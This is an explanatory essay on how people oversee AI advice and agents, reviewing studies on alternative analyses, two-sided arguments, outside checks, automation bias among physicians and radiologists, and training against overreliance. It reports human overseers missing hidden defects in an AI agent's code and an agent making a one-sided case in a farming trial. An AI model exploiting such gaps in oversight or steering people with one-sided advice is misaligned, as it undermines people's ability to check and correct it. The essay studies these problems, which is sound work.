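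Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, measured how seeing alternative analyses changes people's conclusions. At the University of Washington, 48 people with some knowledge of statistics estimated the answers to two research questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. The researchers had nine defensible analyses of each question, which gave very different results. On one question, participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. On the other, they saw either three or all nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. After seeing the analyses for each question, participants estimated its answer again.

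| Outcome | Change when people saw several analyses |
|---|---|
| Weight on the extreme result | 0.28 lower |
| Time spent reviewing | 138 seconds longer |
| Difficulty of the material, on a nine-point scale | 0.67 points higher |
| Effort caused by the display, on a nine-point scale | 0.41 points higher |

Their final estimates were also closer to the median of the nine results. Showing three analyses seemed to provide most of the benefit, since showing all nine lowered the weight by only another 0.08, which could easily be chance. The researchers excluded weights below −0.5 or above 1.5, a rule they had not preregistered, but the main effect was large enough that this probably matters little.

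Someone who ignored a crowded display would also give the extreme result little weight, so the numbers alone can't rule out stubbornness, but the participants' own accounts make it less likely. Several said they had become less certain or settled on the middle result, and only one described discounting the analyses. Another chose the analysis closest to their own beliefs, which shows how showing people several results could help them keep the view they started with.

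People rarely think of alternatives by themselves. When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or statistical model. But the alternatives participants saw came from human experts, and an agent that had to generate its own might offer poor ones or leave out the most important one.

Showing people the options also doesn't ensure that they weigh them. *Atlas* (2026) describes a researcher whose agent sometimes listed possible decisions with reasons for each. The researcher reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, but ranking the options makes it easy for people to avoid choosing for themselves. Some of the Washington participants still wanted the AI to mark the option it recommended.

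Researchers disagree about when to show these choices. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, because reviewing the finished work is not enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prefer a review afterwards, since constant questions would defeat the purpose of delegating. For the farming cooperative, a reasonable compromise would be for the agent to stop and ask about choices that could reverse the recommendation, such as how to measure productivity, and list the rest at the end.

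### Arguments for both options

An agent could argue for yield per hectare and for yield per operating cost at equal length, without recommending either, instead of making a one-sided case as it did in the farming trial. The Washington study gives some support for this, but its participants compared results and brief reasons rather than two full arguments.

Two-sided advice has drawbacks when only one diagnosis is right. A model can write a fluent case for the wrong one, and giving both equal space suggests that they are equally likely. Two-sided advice also gives every physician an argument for the diagnosis she already holds, so it could help her keep a wrong diagnosis as well as a right one. Spitzer and colleagues' results for lists of five diagnoses suggest that offering more options doesn't always help either.

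The physician might do better to ask what she would expect to find if the patient had an embolism, and what she would expect if he had pneumonia. The answers would point her to the swollen calf, which she can examine herself. Researchers could test this by measuring discrimination under one-sided arguments, two-sided arguments and lists of expected findings. Each decision would require at least twice as much reading.

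### Checking outside the chat

Asking a model to defend its answer may only produce more arguments for it, as the consultants who questioned GPT-4 found. A check outside the chat can give the physician evidence that neither she nor the model has shaped. But it helps her choose between their diagnoses only if the result would differ depending on which is right. An ultrasound that finds a clot in the patient's calf would favour embolism, whereas confirming his mild fever would help little, because both conditions can cause fever.

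People often choose checks that can't settle the question. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an AI agent's work on code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In the software survey, 73.9% of respondents reviewed an agent's changes by hand, which is weak evidence of how many errors they caught.

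Access to outside sources isn't enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they could use their usual references. A stricter rule would require professionals to name a result that would change their minds before they look anything up. This should reduce both stubbornness and deference, but it takes time, and some decisive tests are expensive or carry risks for the patient.

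### Training and experience

The physicians in that trial had also taken a course on AI, but their scores still dropped. The 2026 trial of warnings required at least ten hours of training, according to the registry page *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. The warnings raised scores even so. Cusacovich and colleagues cite other work suggesting that AI support helps more when physicians also receive training. But neither trial with planted errors compared trained physicians with untrained ones.

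Experience in the subject seems to offer partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while being shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

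| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better without rejecting more of the correct ones, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart. Even so, they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

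Practice with feedback led Jones and colleagues' participants to adjust how far they deferred to a model, so it seems more promising than general lessons about AI errors, which may only make people more suspicious of all advice. A hospital could have physicians work through past cases with the model it uses, including some the model got wrong, and show them the true diagnosis after each one. This training would take staff time and couldn't replace years of experience, and the hospital would have to repeat some of it whenever an update changed the kinds of errors the model makes.
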